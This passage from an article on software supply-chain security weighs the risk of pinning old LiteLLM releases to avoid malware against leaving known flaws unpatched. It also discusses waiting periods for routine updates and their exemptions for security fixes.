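Staying on an old version of LiteLLM to avoid malware can leave users exposed to other flaws. After the March attack, its developers advised people to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier and listed 20 PyPI releases they had verified as free of malware. Eight of those releases, from 1.81.16 to 1.82.6, contained the database flaw identified a month later as CVE-2026-42208. On 30 March the developers released version 1.83.0, which fixed a critical flaw in an optional login method. A company that had pinned 1.82.6 and then stopped updating would have avoided the malware but kept a gateway whose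 database an outsider could read.

Most of the conflict disappears if the wait applies only to routine updates. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose dependency upgrades automatically, skip the waiting period for security updates by default, according to PyPI's staff. The fix for the Starlette flaw of May 2026 came out on 21 May, and the Python advisory came out on 22 May. The chatbot company would have received the fix on 24 May with a three-day wait alone, but could have had it on 22 May with the exemption.

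The exemption has two weaknesses:

- It depends on an advisory. A fix that the developers release without announcing it, or before GitHub has reviewed the report, waits like any other update.
- It gives attackers another reason to forge advisories, because a release listed as a fix skips the waiting period. A tool that acts on the exemption therefore needs a feed it can verify.

Waiting one day before installing a new release would have avoided all three hijacked PyPI releases in the table, and it delays an unlabelled security fix by only a day. A longer wait is worthwhile for build tools such as scanners, which have broad access and rarely need urgent upgrades. For a gateway on the public internet, a day is probably enough for routine releases. If an urgent fix can't wait a day, staff can compare the new package with its tagged source code before installing it. This takes some time but would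 have exposed the malicious LiteLLM release in October.
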